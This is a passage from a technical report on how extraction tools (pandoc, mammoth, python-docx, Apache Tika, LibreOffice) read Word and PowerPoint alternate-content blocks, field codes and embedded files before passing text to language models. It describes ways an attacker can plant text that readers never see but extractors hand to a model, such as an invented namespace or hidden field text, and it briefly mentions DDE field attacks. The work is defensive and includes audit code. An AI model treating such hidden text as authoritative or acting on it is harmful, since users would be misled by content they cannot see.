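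Mammoth has the same policy. According to *NEWS*, the change log of its Python version, release 0.3.26 made it always use the Fallback. Mammoth puts the text of a box in a separate paragraph after the one that contains the box. Later releases also read text inside VML rectangles and groups of shapes. markitdown uses mammoth to convert Word files, so it should return the Fallback as well.

One of Li's examples appears to contradict this. A floating text box puts "not" between "is" and "valid" in the paragraph "the contract is valid", and markitdown left out the box. Li doesn't give the file's markup, but a box saved without a Fallback would explain the result, because mammoth would have nothing to read. Socket's *mammoth-styled*, which compares two releases of a modified copy of mammoth, shows code that returns nothing when a block has no Fallback. A tester should therefore try one text box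 with both branches and another with only a Choice. Scripts that generate documents may well leave out the Fallback, since current Word doesn't need it.

The "not" example also shows that a converter can choose the right branch and still put the text in the wrong place. Docling returned the box but put its text after the paragraph, so the model received "the contract is valid" followed by a stray "not".

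Pandoc 3.8 searches each paragraph for text boxes inside a `v:shape` element in a Fallback (Rosenthal and Yakimov, source code). If it finds one, it replaces the whole paragraph with the paragraphs from the box. In the example, "Supplier status:" disappears along with "approved". This happens even when the two copies agree, so an ordinary document can lose a sentence because someone anchored a text box to its paragraph.

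Some shapes that contain text use `v:rect` instead of `v:shape`. Pandoc's search doesn't match these, so their text is dropped. If the rectangle is alone in its paragraph, pandoc can treat it as a horizontal line. Pandoc's handling of text boxes had changed by version 3.10, so newer versions need their own test.

### Programs that take neither or both

python-docx reads the text elements directly inside a run, and in the example the run contains only the block. The box is therefore missing from the paragraph text, whichever branch a reader would see.

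The reader in docx-rs 0.4.20, a Rust library, skips to the Fallback's closing tag and returns an empty object, so "rejected" can't reach its output. The marker test will show whether "approved" does.

docx4j can give different answers depending on how a program uses it. Gabor's application stopped finding text boxes once Word 2016 had wrapped them in alternate content. In version 2.8.0, the list of a paragraph's contents also left out the block, yet the library's utility for extracting text returned the words inside it. A utility that collects all the text under a paragraph will return a box's words twice if both copies are there.

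In *textboxes duplcated after import from docx*, a user of the e-book program calibre reports that it imported the contents of every text box twice, which the developers fixed. The report doesn't give the cause, but reading both branches would have that effect. Duplicated text is easier to notice than a missing text box and does less harm to a model's answer, although it can distort a count or a total.

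### LibreOffice checks the prefix

Many pipelines use LibreOffice to turn Word files into PDFs or images. Its code for importing Word files, in LibreOffice's *OOXMLFastContextHandler.cxx*, compares the text of `Requires` with the prefixes `wps`, `wpg` and `w14`. If one matches, LibreOffice uses that Choice and ignores the Fallback. Vajna (2020), in *core.git*, added `w14` as a step towards supporting a custom number format, which shows that these blocks can contain settings for list numbers as well as text boxes.

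A prefix is only an abbreviation, and whoever writes the file can pick another. If the example used `shape` for the same namespace and had `Requires="shape"`, Word would look up the namespace and show "approved". LibreOffice, going by this code, would find no match and show "rejected". LibreOffice's *Module oox (master) 1*, the import code for other Office content, also relies on a list because, according to a comment in the code, the program can no longer access the namespaces at that point.

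Files saved by Word use the usual prefixes, so ordinary text boxes should come out correctly. If a file comes from an unknown sender, a PDF made with LibreOffice doesn't prove what Word shows. Current versions of LibreOffice may behave differently, which can be tested by converting a copy of the example with a renamed prefix.

### PowerPoint

On a slide, an alternate content block can wrap a whole shape. Microsoft's *2.2.3 Content Part Extensions* describes one with a PowerPoint 2010 version as the Choice and an ordinary shape as the Fallback. Equations can also be stored in these blocks, and the bug report *OpenXML* concerns a presentation with an inline equation stored this way. If the block wraps the shape that contains the equation, any ordinary words in that shape are inside the block too.

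Of the PowerPoint extractors that Li tested, only Tika returned the Choice. The rest probably dropped it because of python-pptx, which markitdown, unstructured and Docling use to read slides. python-pptx lists the shapes on a slide by looking for tags it recognises, and `mc:AlternateContent` isn't one of them.

Apache Tika returned the text because it uses Apache POI. The developer kiwiwings (2017) added support for these blocks to POI's slide code in *Revision 1803397*. The code in Apache POI's *Add handling of alternate content elements* builds shapes from the contents of the first Choice without checking `Requires`. This gives the right result for normal presentations, but if PowerPoint can't use that Choice, POI would still return it while the audience sees the Fallback.

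Li's extractor, Prism, keeps the Choice in Word and Excel files on the grounds that a reader following the standard would do so. This matches Word for ordinary text boxes. But as Li describes it, the method has the same weakness as POI's code. If an attacker writes a Choice that requires an invented namespace, Word shows the Fallback and Prism returns the hidden text.

### Choosing the branch that Word would choose

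An extractor can apply the standard's rule with Word's list of namespaces in place of its own. It doesn't need to support the drawing, because the text in a Word text box consists of ordinary `w:p` paragraphs in either branch. The functions below do this for any part parsed with lxml:

```python
W = "{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/wordprocessingml/2006/main}"
MC = "{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/markup-compatibility/2006}"
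WORD = "http://schemas.microsoft.com/office/word/2010/"
UNDERSTOOD = {WORD + "wordprocessingShape", WORD + "wordprocessingGroup",
              WORD + "wordprocessingCanvas", WORD + "wordprocessingInk",
              WORD + "wordml"}

def selected(block):
    for choice in block.findall(MC + "Choice"):
        needed = [choice.nsmap.get(p) for p in choice.get("Requires", "").split()]
        if needed and all(n in UNDERSTOOD for n in needed):
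            return choice
    return block.find(MC + "Fallback")

def branch_texts(root):
    """Text of every branch, for comparison. Run this first."""
    for block in root.iter(MC + "AlternateContent"):
        yield ["".join(t.text or "" for t in b.iter(W + "t")) for b in block]

def keep_selected(root):
    for block in list(root.iter(MC + "AlternateContent")):
        keep = selected(block)
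        for branch in list(block):
            if branch is not keep:
                block.remove(branch)
```

For the example, `branch_texts` gives `approved` and `rejected`. After `keep_selected` runs, the text in the remaining `w:t` elements is `Supplier status: approved`. The code looks up each prefix in `nsmap`, so renaming a prefix doesn't change the result.

The list of namespaces is incomplete because newer versions of Word understand more of them. A tester can check a particular version by putting a namespace in the example's `Requires` and opening the file in that version. Word shows "approved" if it understands the namespace and "rejected" if it doesn't. PowerPoint needs its own list and test file.

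If a Choice requires a namespace that isn't on the list, the extractor should try the next Choice and then the Fallback, as the standard prescribes. It should also log the namespace, since the list may be out of date and Word may be showing the skipped Choice. If Word supports the namespace but the extractor can't find any text in the Choice, as might happen with a chart, the extractor can reasonably use the Fallback's text and log that it may not match the page. If neither branch has readable text, the extractor should include a note for the model that something is missing at that point.

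If both branches contain text, any difference between them is worth checking. Text in only one branch can be harmless, because the Fallback may be a picture. Saving an edited file may remove a mismatch. Under the standard, a program works on a version of the document without the branches it didn't select, so Word has to write a new Fallback when someone saves the file. The word "rejected" should then disappear, and only the original file can show that it was there.

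These checks need to cover headers, footers and notes as well as the body. An alternate content block can also be the outermost element of a part. Lightrun's *Consider supporting alternate content blocks at root of part content*, a copy of a GitHub issue, reports that Office opens such a part but Microsoft's Open XML SDK, a .NET library, doesn't load it. An extractor that uses the SDK could lose all the text in that part.

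### Programs that write the file back

Translation software has a good reason to read both branches. If it translates only one, the language a reader sees will depend on the program that opens the file, as ysavourel (2011) points out in *DOCX file with AlternateContent in document.xml doesn't merge back properly*. That discussion is about a bug in the Okapi framework, a set of open-source tools for translators, that damaged Word files containing alternate content. The fixed version, from 2013, extracts text from the Fallback and from any Choice that requires `wps`, even though translators may then see the same sentence twice.

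The same applies to a coding agent that edits documents. If a user asks it to change "approved" to "suspended" and it changes only the Choice, Word shows the new status while pandoc and mammoth still return the old one. The agent should update both copies, or open the file in Word and edit it there. An extractor that only supplies text to a model doesn't write to the file, so it needs only the branch Word shows.

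## Field codes: instructions to Word and their stored results

Fields supply text such as page numbers, tables of contents and citations. Word shows the result stored beside the field code and normally hides the code. An extractor may wrongly return the code or lose the result, and the stored result may be out of date.

### How a file stores a field

The test file for this section is a short contract. It gives the payment term inside a bookmark called `term`, and a field repeats the term in the next paragraph. Someone has changed the term from 30 days to 60 without updating the field.

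```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Payment is due in </w:t></w:r>
  <w:bookmarkStart w:id="1" w:name="term"/>
  <w:r><w:t>60</w:t></w:r>
  <w:bookmarkEnd w:id="1"/>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve"> days.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">Late fees start after </w:t></w:r>
  <w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="begin"/></w:r>
  <w:r><w:instrText xml:space="preserve"> REF term </w:instrText></w:r>
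  <w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="separate"/></w:r>
  <w:r><w:t>30</w:t></w:r>
  <w:r><w:fldChar w:fldCharType="end"/></w:r>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve"> days.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
```

The code sits between the `begin` and `separate` markers, in `w:instrText`. The result sits between `separate` and `end`, in ordinary runs. Short fields can use a more compact form, which keeps the code in an attribute:

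```xml
<w:fldSimple w:instr=" REF term ">
  <w:r><w:t>30</w:t></w:r>
</w:fldSimple>
```

Fields can contain other fields, either in their results or in their code. A table of contents is one field whose result runs over many paragraphs, and each line usually contains a `HYPERLINK` field, which in turn contains a `PAGEREF` field for the page number. In a form letter, the code of an `IF` field may contain a `MERGEFIELD` whose value it tests. A program that reads fields therefore needs a stack to match each `end` marker with the most recently opened field that is still open.

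### The code, the stored result and the updated result

The field in the test file involves three different texts:

- The code is `REF term`, which tells Word to copy the text of the bookmark.
- The stored result is `30`.
- The updated result is `60`. The field doesn't contain it, and Word gets it by carrying out the instruction again.

When someone opens the contract, Word shows 60 days in the first paragraph and 30 in the second. An extractor that returns stored results gives the model the same contradiction. After someone updates the field and saves the file, the reader and the model both get 60 days in each paragraph.

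Excel treats formulas differently from the way Word treats fields. Liu and colleagues put a false stored result of 92,874 beside a formula in a spreadsheet. Excel recalculated the formula on opening and showed 57,299, but all eight spreadsheet tools they tested returned the false number. A stale field in the body of a Word document usually misleads both the reader and the model. They get different text mainly when Word updates a field on screen and nobody saves the file.

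### When Word updates a field

A reader can update a field by pressing F9 in it or by right-clicking it and choosing Update Field. If the field is a cross-reference to a bookmark that no longer exists, Word replaces the result with an error message such as "Error! Reference source not found." Once someone saves the file, extractors return that message as part of the sentence.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Word updates fields when a document opens. *Insert, edit, and view fields in Word* states that it does so by default. A Microsoft support article says that opening a document updates the fields in headers and footers, with a few exceptions, but not all those in the main body. *Field codes do not update automatically when document is opened* describes a case that fits neither account, in which a revision number in a header or footer stayed the same until the user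 updated it by hand. The field type and the version of Word probably matter, so an auditor should test the fields that the organisation's documents use.

A date field can show one date on the page while the file stores another. If a letter written on 3 March has a `DATE` field in its header, Word may show the current date to everyone who opens the letter. But according to the support article, Word keeps automatic updates only when someone saves the file. Until then, an extractor that reads headers returns 3 March.

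Word has an option called "Update fields before printing", described in Microsoft's *Some fields are updated while other fields are not*. According to Microsoft, it belongs to the `Options` object in Word's programming interface, so it is a setting of the program and not of the document. Two colleagues with different settings can therefore print the same contract and get 30 days on one copy and 60 days on the other. *Dealing with Fields in Microsoft Word* describes another option, which makes Word print the codes instead of the results.

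If `word/settings.xml` contains `<w:updateFields w:val="true"/>`, Word offers to update the fields when the document opens. Programs that generate documents use this setting because they can't calculate page numbers. Their tables of contents may be empty or contain a placeholder until someone accepts the update. A pipeline that reads the file directly gets the empty table or the placeholder.

The `w:dirty` attribute marks an individual field's result as out of date, and `w:fldLock`, which the marker file uses, stops Word from updating that field.

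### What extractors return

The table gives the expected text for the number of days in the second paragraph.

| Route | With `w:fldChar` | With `w:fldSimple` |
|---|---|---|
| Word, before updating | `30` | `30` |
| Word, after updating | `60` | `60` |
| `every_part`, `body_text_nodes` | `REF term 30` | `30` |
| `body_wt` | `30` | `30` |
| pandoc 3.8 | `30` | – |
| python-docx, paragraph text | `30` | – |
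| markitdown | `30` | – |
| Apache Tika | `30` | `30` |
| Rendering route | `30` or `60`, depending on the renderer | `30` or `60` |

The last column matters most because three common tools probably drop text that the reader sees. python-docx builds a paragraph's text only from the runs and hyperlinks directly inside it, so it would skip text inside `w:fldSimple`. The model would receive "Late fees start after days." and might answer that the contract doesn't say when the fees start.

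The rows for markitdown and Tika are predictions based on the libraries beneath them, mammoth and Apache POI, so they need testing first.

Extractors that take every text node return the field code from the longer form but miss it in the shorter form, which stores it in an attribute. A marker test that uses only one form can therefore lead to wrong conclusions about how a pipeline treats fields.

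### How pandoc reads a field

Pandoc's source code shows the process in detail. In the part by Rosenthal and Yakimov, the program handles the longer form as follows:

1. At a `begin` marker, it puts a new field on the stack.
2. It joins the text of all the `w:instrText` elements that follow. Word may split one code over several of them, and a comment in the source gives an index entry for "Kay, Alan" split into three.
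3. At `separate`, it parses the joined code to find the field's type.
4. It collects the runs that follow as the field's content.
5. At `end`, it takes the field off the stack and adds it to the field around it, or to the paragraph if there is none.

Pandoc's parser recognises links, page references, index entries and the codes of three reference managers. It treats every other field type as unknown, and Pandoc then passes on the stored result as ordinary text, which is why the test file gives `30`. Pandoc never recalculates the result.

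For a `HYPERLINK` field, Pandoc combines the stored result with the address from the code, so part of the code can reach the model in Markdown output. The output also depends on the tool version, because a November 2025 change listed in Pandoc's history added links for `REF` fields with the `\h` switch.

`w:fldSimple` appears only in the code that removes labels such as "Table 2" from captions. Elsewhere the program drops the element and its text without a warning, as it does with `altChunk`.

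The source also suggests a problem with fields inside other fields' codes. The program can close an inner field in another field's result, but it has no step for closing a `MERGEFIELD` inside the code of an `IF` field. The inner field then stays open for the rest of the document. Ordinary paragraphs still come through because the program empties open fields at the end of each one. It skips that step for paragraphs with their own list numbering, so their text would move into the next ordinary paragraph, or disappear if none follows. A tester can check a particular release by converting a file that has such an `IF` field above a numbered list.

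### Codes with text that never appears

Some fields have no visible result. An `XE` field marks a place for the index, and its entry appears only in the index, if the document has one. `TC` and `TA` fields do the same for tables of contents and tables of legal authorities. Alt+F9, which switches Word between results and codes, does not reveal these three types or `PRIVATE` fields, according to *Dealing with Fields in Microsoft Word*. A reviewer who uses it to look for hidden text will miss them. Word's button for showing hidden text and paragraph marks does reveal index entries.

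Since December 2024, pandoc has kept the text of an index entry as an attribute of an empty element. A word placed only in an `XE` field should therefore be absent from plain text but present in Markdown:

```
[]{.indexref entry="QXINDEX"}
```

An `IF` field holds a sentence for each outcome. Suppose a contract contains this code:

```
IF 60 > 45 "Approval required." "No approval needed."
```

Word shows "Approval required." A function that extracts every text node returns the condition, both possible sentences and then the stored result. A model may be able to infer which sentence applies, but a search index will match the document to a query about contracts that need no approval.

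Word writes field codes in `w:instrText`, but another program could put a `w:t` element between a field's `begin` and `separate`. Word should treat that text as part of the instruction and not display it. `body_wt` and python-docx would return it and, judging by its source code, pandoc would too. A filter that removes `w:instrText` would leave it in place. An auditor can test this by putting marker text there, confirming that Word hides it, and then running the extractors.

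### Citation data

The largest field codes in ordinary documents come from reference managers, programs that insert and format citations. By default, Zotero stores the data for each citation in a Word field, behind the formatted text. In *Why field code in MS Word contain so much informations*, a user shows the code behind the citation "(Allen 2011, 188)". The code contains two more copies of the citation, links to the item in the user's library, and a record of the book with its abstract.

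Sharing is one reason for storing so much data. *Embedded CSL fields in Mendeley Word & OO documents*, by a software engineer at Mendeley, another reference manager, explains that Mendeley's fields had held only its own identifiers. It says that storing all the data needed for formatting would make it easier to share documents between users, and perhaps with users of other reference managers. The format still includes abstracts, according to the January 2026 list in *Zotero to CSL Mappings* (2026).

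A single field code can be very long. In *full citation CSL spontaneously appeared in text*, Word began to show the codes in someone's document, and the code for one citation of two works ran for several pages. A raw XML sweep of a thesis with hundreds of citations would send every code to the model, and the codes may fill much of its input.

A model may also report an abstract's claims as the author's own, because a sweep that removes the tags leaves the abstract in the middle of the author's paragraph. The author may never have read it, since reference managers often import abstracts automatically. A stranger's text can therefore enter a document without anyone tampering with the file. A sweep of academic documents will pick up a good deal of prose that no reader sees. Li's prevalence count doesn't cover imported abstracts because it leaves out field codes.

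Most other routes return only the visible citation. LibreOffice also keeps the citation separate from the field code. *Fields for Zotero* includes a listing of LibreOffice's internal document, with the citation in the text and the code in a separate parameter.

By default, Pandoc returns the formatted citation. With its `citations` extension turned on, it reads the embedded data, puts the references in the document's metadata, and omits the bibliography that Zotero or EndNote generated. The model then loses a bibliography that the reader can see if the pipeline keeps only the body, and it may receive the references' abstracts if the pipeline also keeps the metadata.

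The Zotero plugin for Word has an Unlink Citations command that, according to Zotero, removes the field codes. Authors can use it on a final copy, but Zotero can no longer update the citations in that copy. An extraction pipeline can drop the codes from its own output.

### Fields that bring in outside text

An `INCLUDETEXT` field inserts text from another file. A company might use it to put its standard terms, kept on a shared drive, into every contract. The field code contains the file's path, which can also be a web address. The stored result contains the terms as Word last imported them, so most extractors return the terms that the reader sees. When someone updates the field, Word reads the file again, so the new text depends on what the file contains and whether that person's computer can open it.

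Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) is an old Windows mechanism that lets one program request data from another. The code of a `DDE` or `DDEAUTO` field names a program, a document and an item in it, and Word requests an update of `DDEAUTO` fields when the file opens. In 2017 attackers used such fields to start programs on people's computers. A December 2017 update from Microsoft turned DDE off in Word by default. Administrators can turn it back on with the `AllowDDE` registry setting, where 0 keeps it off, 1 allows requests only to programs already running, and 2 allows all requests.

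Extraction does not carry out either kind of instruction. A sweep returns the code as text, and an extractor that skips codes returns only the last stored result. The outside source matters if the pipeline, or an agent with access to Word, opens the document and updates its fields. Extracting the text without updating the fields is safer.

A `HYPERLINK` or `INCLUDETEXT` field can also store its address in the field code, with no relationship in any .rels file. An audit that lists external targets by walking the relationships would then miss that address.

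### PowerPoint's fields

PowerPoint has a much simpler element, `a:fld`, mainly for slide numbers and dates:

```xml
<a:fld id="{5B2E7C10-8D4F-4A6B-9C31-0E7F2A9D6B48}" type="slidenum">
  <a:rPr lang="en-GB"/>
  <a:t>4</a:t>
</a:fld>
```

PowerPoint's field element, `a:fld`, has a type instead of a field code, and it can't contain other fields. PowerPoint calculates the slide number it displays, regardless of the text stored in `a:t`. If a script reorders the slides without updating the stored numbers, the audience sees the correct numbers, but an extractor returns the old ones. The element can also carry hidden text. If `QXSLIDE` replaces the stored number, PowerPoint should still show the slide's number, while any function that collects `a:t` elements returns `QXSLIDE`.

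Two scripts that use the same library can extract different text. In python-pptx, a paragraph's `text` includes its fields, but a loop over its `runs` omits them. Pandoc, which gained PowerPoint input in November 2025, also needs to be tested to see whether it includes fields.

### Listing the fields in a part

The function below returns the code and stored result of every Word field in a part. It uses the same `W` prefix as the earlier functions.

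```python
def fields(root):
    stack = []
    for e in root.iter():
        if e.tag == W + "fldSimple":
            yield (e.get(W + "instr", ""),
                   "".join(t.text or "" for t in e.iter(W + "t")))
        elif e.tag == W + "fldChar":
            kind = e.get(W + "fldCharType")
            if kind == "begin":
                stack.append({"code": "", "result": "", "now": "code"})
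            elif kind == "separate" and stack:
                stack[-1]["now"] = "result"
            elif kind == "end" and stack:
                done = stack.pop()
                yield done["code"], done["result"]
        elif e.tag in (W + "instrText", W + "t"):
            for field in reversed(stack):
                field[field["now"]] += e.text or ""
                if field["now"] == "code":
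                    break
```

For the test file, it gives ` REF term ` and `30`. It should run on headers, footers and notes as well as the body, and after `keep_selected`, so that a field in a text box doesn't appear twice.

The first word of a code identifies the field's type, so an auditor can quickly sort a long list by it. Codes that begin with `ADDIN ZOTERO_ITEM` are normal in academic work, though the text inside them can come from anyone. `INCLUDETEXT`, `DDE` and `DDEAUTO` are rarer and worth checking. For a plain `REF` field, the auditor can compare the stored result, here 30, with the bookmark's text, here 60. Word also shows 30, so the auditor has reason to ask the sender which term applies, and the extractor shouldn't silently correct the mismatch.

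## Embedded objects and attached files

A Word or PowerPoint file can contain other complete files, such as a workbook, a PDF or a second Word document. The page or slide shows a picture of the inner file, or an icon with its name. Most extractors skip the inner file's contents. A few, including Apache Tika, open it and add its text to the outer document's, so a model given a one-page report can also receive thousands of spreadsheet rows.

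### A picture in front of a file

In the marker file, the embedded document takes up one run:

```xml
<w:r>
  <w:object>
    <v:shape id="ole1" style="width:160pt;height:40pt">
      <v:imagedata r:id="rId6"/>
    </v:shape>
    <o:OLEObject Type="Embed" ProgID="Word.Document.12" ShapeID="ole1"
      DrawAspect="Content" ObjectID="_1" r:id="rId5"/>
  </w:object>
</w:r>
```

OLE stands for Object Linking and Embedding, Microsoft's system for putting one program's document inside another's. Word uses the two relationship IDs at different times:

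1. When someone opens the file, Word looks up `rId6` and displays that picture, `image1.png`.
2. If the reader double-clicks the picture, Word looks up `rId5` and opens `prices.docx` in the program that `ProgID` identifies.
3. When the reader closes the inner file, Word replaces the picture with a new one.

`DrawAspect="Icon"` marks an object that appears as an icon. `Type="Link"` marks one whose content stays outside the package.

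Embedded files in the current Office formats are usually stored in `word/embeddings` as ordinary packages, and an auditor has to follow the relationships in each one separately. Other kinds of file, such as an attached PDF, are usually stored inside a binary part with a name like `oleObject1.bin`. That part is a small file system, so unpacking it takes a tool that reads OLE files. PowerPoint uses a different element, `p:oleObj`, but like Word it shows a picture for the object.

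### The picture and the content can disagree

The file format does not check whether the picture displayed for an embedded object matches the embedded file. A script that updates an embedded workbook but not its picture creates a mismatch, and anyone with a ZIP tool can create one deliberately. Even an accurate picture may show only a few cells from one sheet of a ten-sheet workbook.

The table gives the expected result for each route when the picture in a supplier report shows "Delivery: 3 days" and the embedded document contains "Delivery: 10 days".

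| Route | Delivery time |
|---|---|
| Word (human view) | 3 days |
| `every_part`, `body_text_nodes`, `body_wt` | – |
| pandoc 3.8 | –, with a reference to the picture |
| python-docx, paragraph text | – |
| Rendering route with a vision model | 3 days |
| Apache Tika, embedded files on | 10 days, and 3 days if text recognition is installed |

The source code by Rosenthal and Yakimov shows why pandoc finds neither. When a run contains `w:object`, pandoc follows the ID in `v:imagedata` and returns the picture with an empty title and description. It does not read `o:OLEObject`.

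The function below pairs each picture with its content so an auditor can open both. `targets` maps the part's relationship IDs to their targets, and `W` is the same prefix as before.

```python
O = "{urn:schemas-microsoft-com:office:office}"
V = "{urn:schemas-microsoft-com:vml}"
R = "{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/2006/relationships}"

def objects(root, targets):
    """Program, preview picture and content of each embedded object."""
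    for obj in root.iter(W + "object"):
        ole = obj.find(O + "OLEObject")
        image = obj.find(".//" + V + "imagedata")
        if ole is not None:
            yield (ole.get("ProgID"),
                   None if image is None else targets.get(image.get(R + "id")),
                   targets.get(ole.get(R + "id")))
```

For the marker file, it gives `Word.Document.12`, `media/image1.png` and `embeddings/prices.docx`.

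### The workbook behind a chart

A chart in Word or PowerPoint normally has a whole Excel workbook behind it. The chart part holds a reference to the plotted cells, a saved copy of their values and a link to the workbook:

```xml
<!-- word/charts/chart1.xml -->
<c:val><c:numRef>
  <c:f>Sheet1!$B$2:$B$3</c:f>
  <c:numCache>
    <c:formatCode>General</c:formatCode>
    <c:pt idx="0"><c:v>12</c:v></c:pt>
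    <c:pt idx="1"><c:v>15</c:v></c:pt>
  </c:numCache>
</c:numRef></c:val>
<!-- further down -->
<c:externalData r:id="rId1"/>
```

Word draws a chart from values saved with it and opens the embedded workbook only when someone edits the data, so the chart can differ from the workbook. The workbook can also hold cells that the chart never plots. When someone copies a chart from Excel and chooses to embed the workbook, the document includes the workbook's other sheets, which may contain salaries or margins.

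`every_part` reads the chart part but not the workbook. In a file that Word has saved, it joins the two values above into `1215`. Pandoc returns only a placeholder for a chart.

A user of Apache Tika 1.21 reported in issue TIKA-2901 that the data points of a Word document's charts appeared at the end of the extracted text, away from the charts. Turning off headers and deleted text did not remove them. The code in the issue read the outer document's text, which suggests that the points came from the chart part rather than the embedded workbook, but the issue doesn't confirm this. A tester can find out by putting one marker in the name of a plotted category and another in a workbook cell outside the plotted range.

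### File names that exist only as drawings

When someone attaches a file as an icon, the file's name appears under the icon but may not be anywhere in the XML. Allison reports in *Reconstruct embedded file names from associated emf files within docx files* that several Tika users had encountered this. In their documents, Word had drawn the name in an EMF file, a picture format made of drawing commands. The same was true of some fairly old documents.

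A user might ask an assistant to summarise the attached "Q3 prices.xlsx", but the extracted text may refer to the attachment only as `oleObject1.bin`. Since version 2.8.0, Tika has tried to recover the file name from the drawing commands. Other extractors need to be tested with a real attachment saved from Word, because a script-generated test file will probably have the name in its XML.

Reading the picture can also add duplicate text, because an EMF preview of a table contains the table's words. Apache Tika's *Introduction to Tika server* describes a filter that deletes the results for EMF pictures but keeps any file found inside them.

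### What Tika returns by default

Whether Tika reads embedded files depends on how a program calls it. The table describes version 4.0.

| Interface | Inner text by default? | Form of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Server, `/tika` | yes | one text for the whole upload |
| Server, `/rmeta` | yes | a list with one entry per file |
| Server, `/unpack` | no | the embedded files themselves, in a ZIP archive |
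| Java, `AutoDetectParser` | yes | one text |
| Java, one specific parser | no, unless the program supplies a parser for them | the outer text |

The last row is the Tika 4.0 change that can also make Tika miss `altChunk` text, and it restores an older default. According to issue TIKA-2096, Apache Tika once skipped embedded files unless the program supplied a parser, which had caused problems for the search engine Solr and Tika's own server. The proposal in that issue was to parse all embedded files from version 2.0 on.

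With `/tika`, it can be hard to see where the outer document's text ends. An embedded file's name may be the only sign of the boundary, and which names appear depends on the version. According to Apache Tika's *Release 3.3.2* (2026), version 2.3.0 began adding more of these names to the text, and 2.4.0 removed some. With `/rmeta`, the first entry is the uploaded document, and the others cover everything inside it at any depth.

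Each `/rmeta` entry also records where the file came from. Apache Tika's *Embedded Document Metadata* recommends using `tk:embedded-id-path` for this. A value of `/1/2` means that file 2 was inside file 1. Other fields give the part name and the relationship ID. An auditor can match the relationship ID to the `r:id` in the body to find where the object sits on the page. The file name is less reliable because Tika makes one up, such as `embedded-1.jpg`, if it can't find one. Another field may hold the path where the author last saved the file, such as `C:\Users\Alice\budget.xlsx`, and there is seldom a good reason to send that to a model.

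An entry or a tag for an embedded file doesn't prove that Tika read the file. *Embedded object not extracted* (Bonniot de Ruisselet, TIKA-1167) showed that Tika 1.4 wrote a tag for an embedded object into its output but extracted only the preview picture. Version 1.7 fixed this.

Tika also skips any embedded files it hasn't started when it runs out of time, but still returns the normal success code, 200, according to Apache Tika's *Tika Server*. The pipeline has to check for the flag that marks the result as incomplete.

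### Search services and loaders that open inner files

Microsoft's list of formats for Azure AI Search, a service that indexes company files, has the same entry for .docx, .pptx and .xlsx: "Extract text, including embedded documents". By default, the service indexes a Word file with an attached email as a single item and puts the text in one field called `content`, according to Microsoft's *Search over Azure Blob Storage content*. It ignores pictures unless the customer adds a processing step. In the delivery example, it would index "10 days" and miss the "3 days" that readers see.

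Solr's built-in extraction module also uses Tika. According to Apache Solr's *Indexing with Solr Cell and Apache Tika*, it joins the text into one `content` field under one document ID. Draft documentation states that extraction inside Solr always includes embedded documents, while extraction through a separate Tika server omits them unless the administrator sets `tikaserver.recursive`. Switching to the server without that setting would therefore remove their text from the index. In issue SOLR-7229, a user suggested indexing attachments as separate child documents, but the project closed the issue without doing so and later removed the component concerned.

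GoodMem, a product that stores documents for retrieval, opens embedded files up to six levels deep, according to its *OOXML Processing Limits*. In Largestack, a small Python framework, `load("file.docx")` uses the framework's own loader, and adding `parser="tika"` sends the file to Tika instead. That argument can change whether a model receives the contents of an attachment.

These are only a few products, and their documentation describes how they are meant to behave. The quickest way to check any other loader is to index the marker file and search for `QXEMBED`.

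### One page and 2,000 rows

Suppose a one-page report on Harrow Lane Paper has 2,400 characters of text and gives the agreed price as 6.85 a ream. It also has a small table, which is the preview of an embedded workbook of past orders. The workbook has 2,000 rows like this one:

```
2026-03-14	HL-20417	A4 copier paper 80gsm	240	4.10	Leeds
```

Each row is 57 characters long, including the tabs and the line break, so the workbook adds 114,000 characters, more than 47 times the length of the report's text. At about three characters per token, a rough guess for text full of numbers, the model would receive about 38,000 extra tokens every time the pipeline passed it the whole file.

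A retrieval system would first cut the text into passages. If it joins the two texts, report first, and cuts every 1,000 characters, it produces 117 passages. Two contain only report text, one contains the end of the report and the first rows, and 114 contain only rows. All 117 are labeled `harrow-lane-report.docx`.

Someone then asks what Harrow Lane charges for A4 paper. If the system returns the five best matches, the rows may well fill all five places, because they mention A4 paper 2,000 times. Only the third passage contains the column headings, so the model can't tell from the others whether 4.10 is a price, a weight or a discount. If it answers 4.10 and cites the report, a colleague who opens the report will see only 6.85.

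Copies of the same workbook make this worse. If fifty reports from one template contain the same workbook, the index has 5,700 passages of identical rows and about 150 that contain any of the reports' own text.

If a service indexes each file as one item, the report will match a search for any product code or city in its embedded workbook. The report may also rank lower than it should in searches for words from its own text, because common ranking formulas give less weight to a match in a longer text.

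### Depth limits, size limits and labels

A depth limit controls how far extraction follows files embedded inside other files. According to Apache Tika's *Setting Limits*, both the depth and the number of embedded files are unlimited by default. With `maxDepth` set to 1, Tika reads the files embedded directly in a document but nothing inside those files. This guards against a file built to exhaust the server and keeps out most forgotten attachments of attachments. Tika would still read the workbook in the Harrow Lane report because it is only one level down.

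A size limit controls cost and crowding. Tika has no limit on the number of characters by default, and its check for files that expand suspiciously starts only after a million characters. GoodMem allows nearly 17 million, enough for almost 300,000 of the rows above. A lower limit can cut off data. If `writeLimit` is 100,000 and the report comes first, Tika would return the report and about 1,700 rows, and a model asked for the total number of orders would add up an incomplete list. Tika sets a flag when it stops early, and the pipeline should pass that flag on. Since version 2.0 the limit has covered the outer and inner text together, so if the inner text comes first, it can push out part of the report. A small, separate limit for each embedded file avoids this.

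Before version 4.0, the Tika server accepted limits in request headers such as `writeLimit` and `maxEmbeddedResources`. It now ignores those headers without an error, and the limits belong in the server's configuration. Anyone who upgrades should check that their limits still work, and should also test the older `X-Tika-Skip-Embedded` header, which turned embedded files off.

Labels fix the wrong citation. If the pipeline stores each `/rmeta` entry separately with a label such as "workbook inside harrow-lane-report.docx", the model can attribute 4.10 to an attachment, and the retrieval system can rank or exclude attachments as a group. Labels don't reduce the amount of text, so they work best with a size limit.

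The label should use Tika's ID path, with the file name only as a description, because the sender chooses the name and could make it misleading. Tika's documentation also warns against creating folders from the readable path, because a crafted name could place a file outside the intended folder. Apache Tika's *Metadata Changes in Tika 4.x* lists `X-TIKA:embedded_depth` as `tk:embedded-depth` from 4.0 on. A filter that drops attachments by the old name would miss them, and the workbook's rows would return to the index.

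## Remote templates and other outside references

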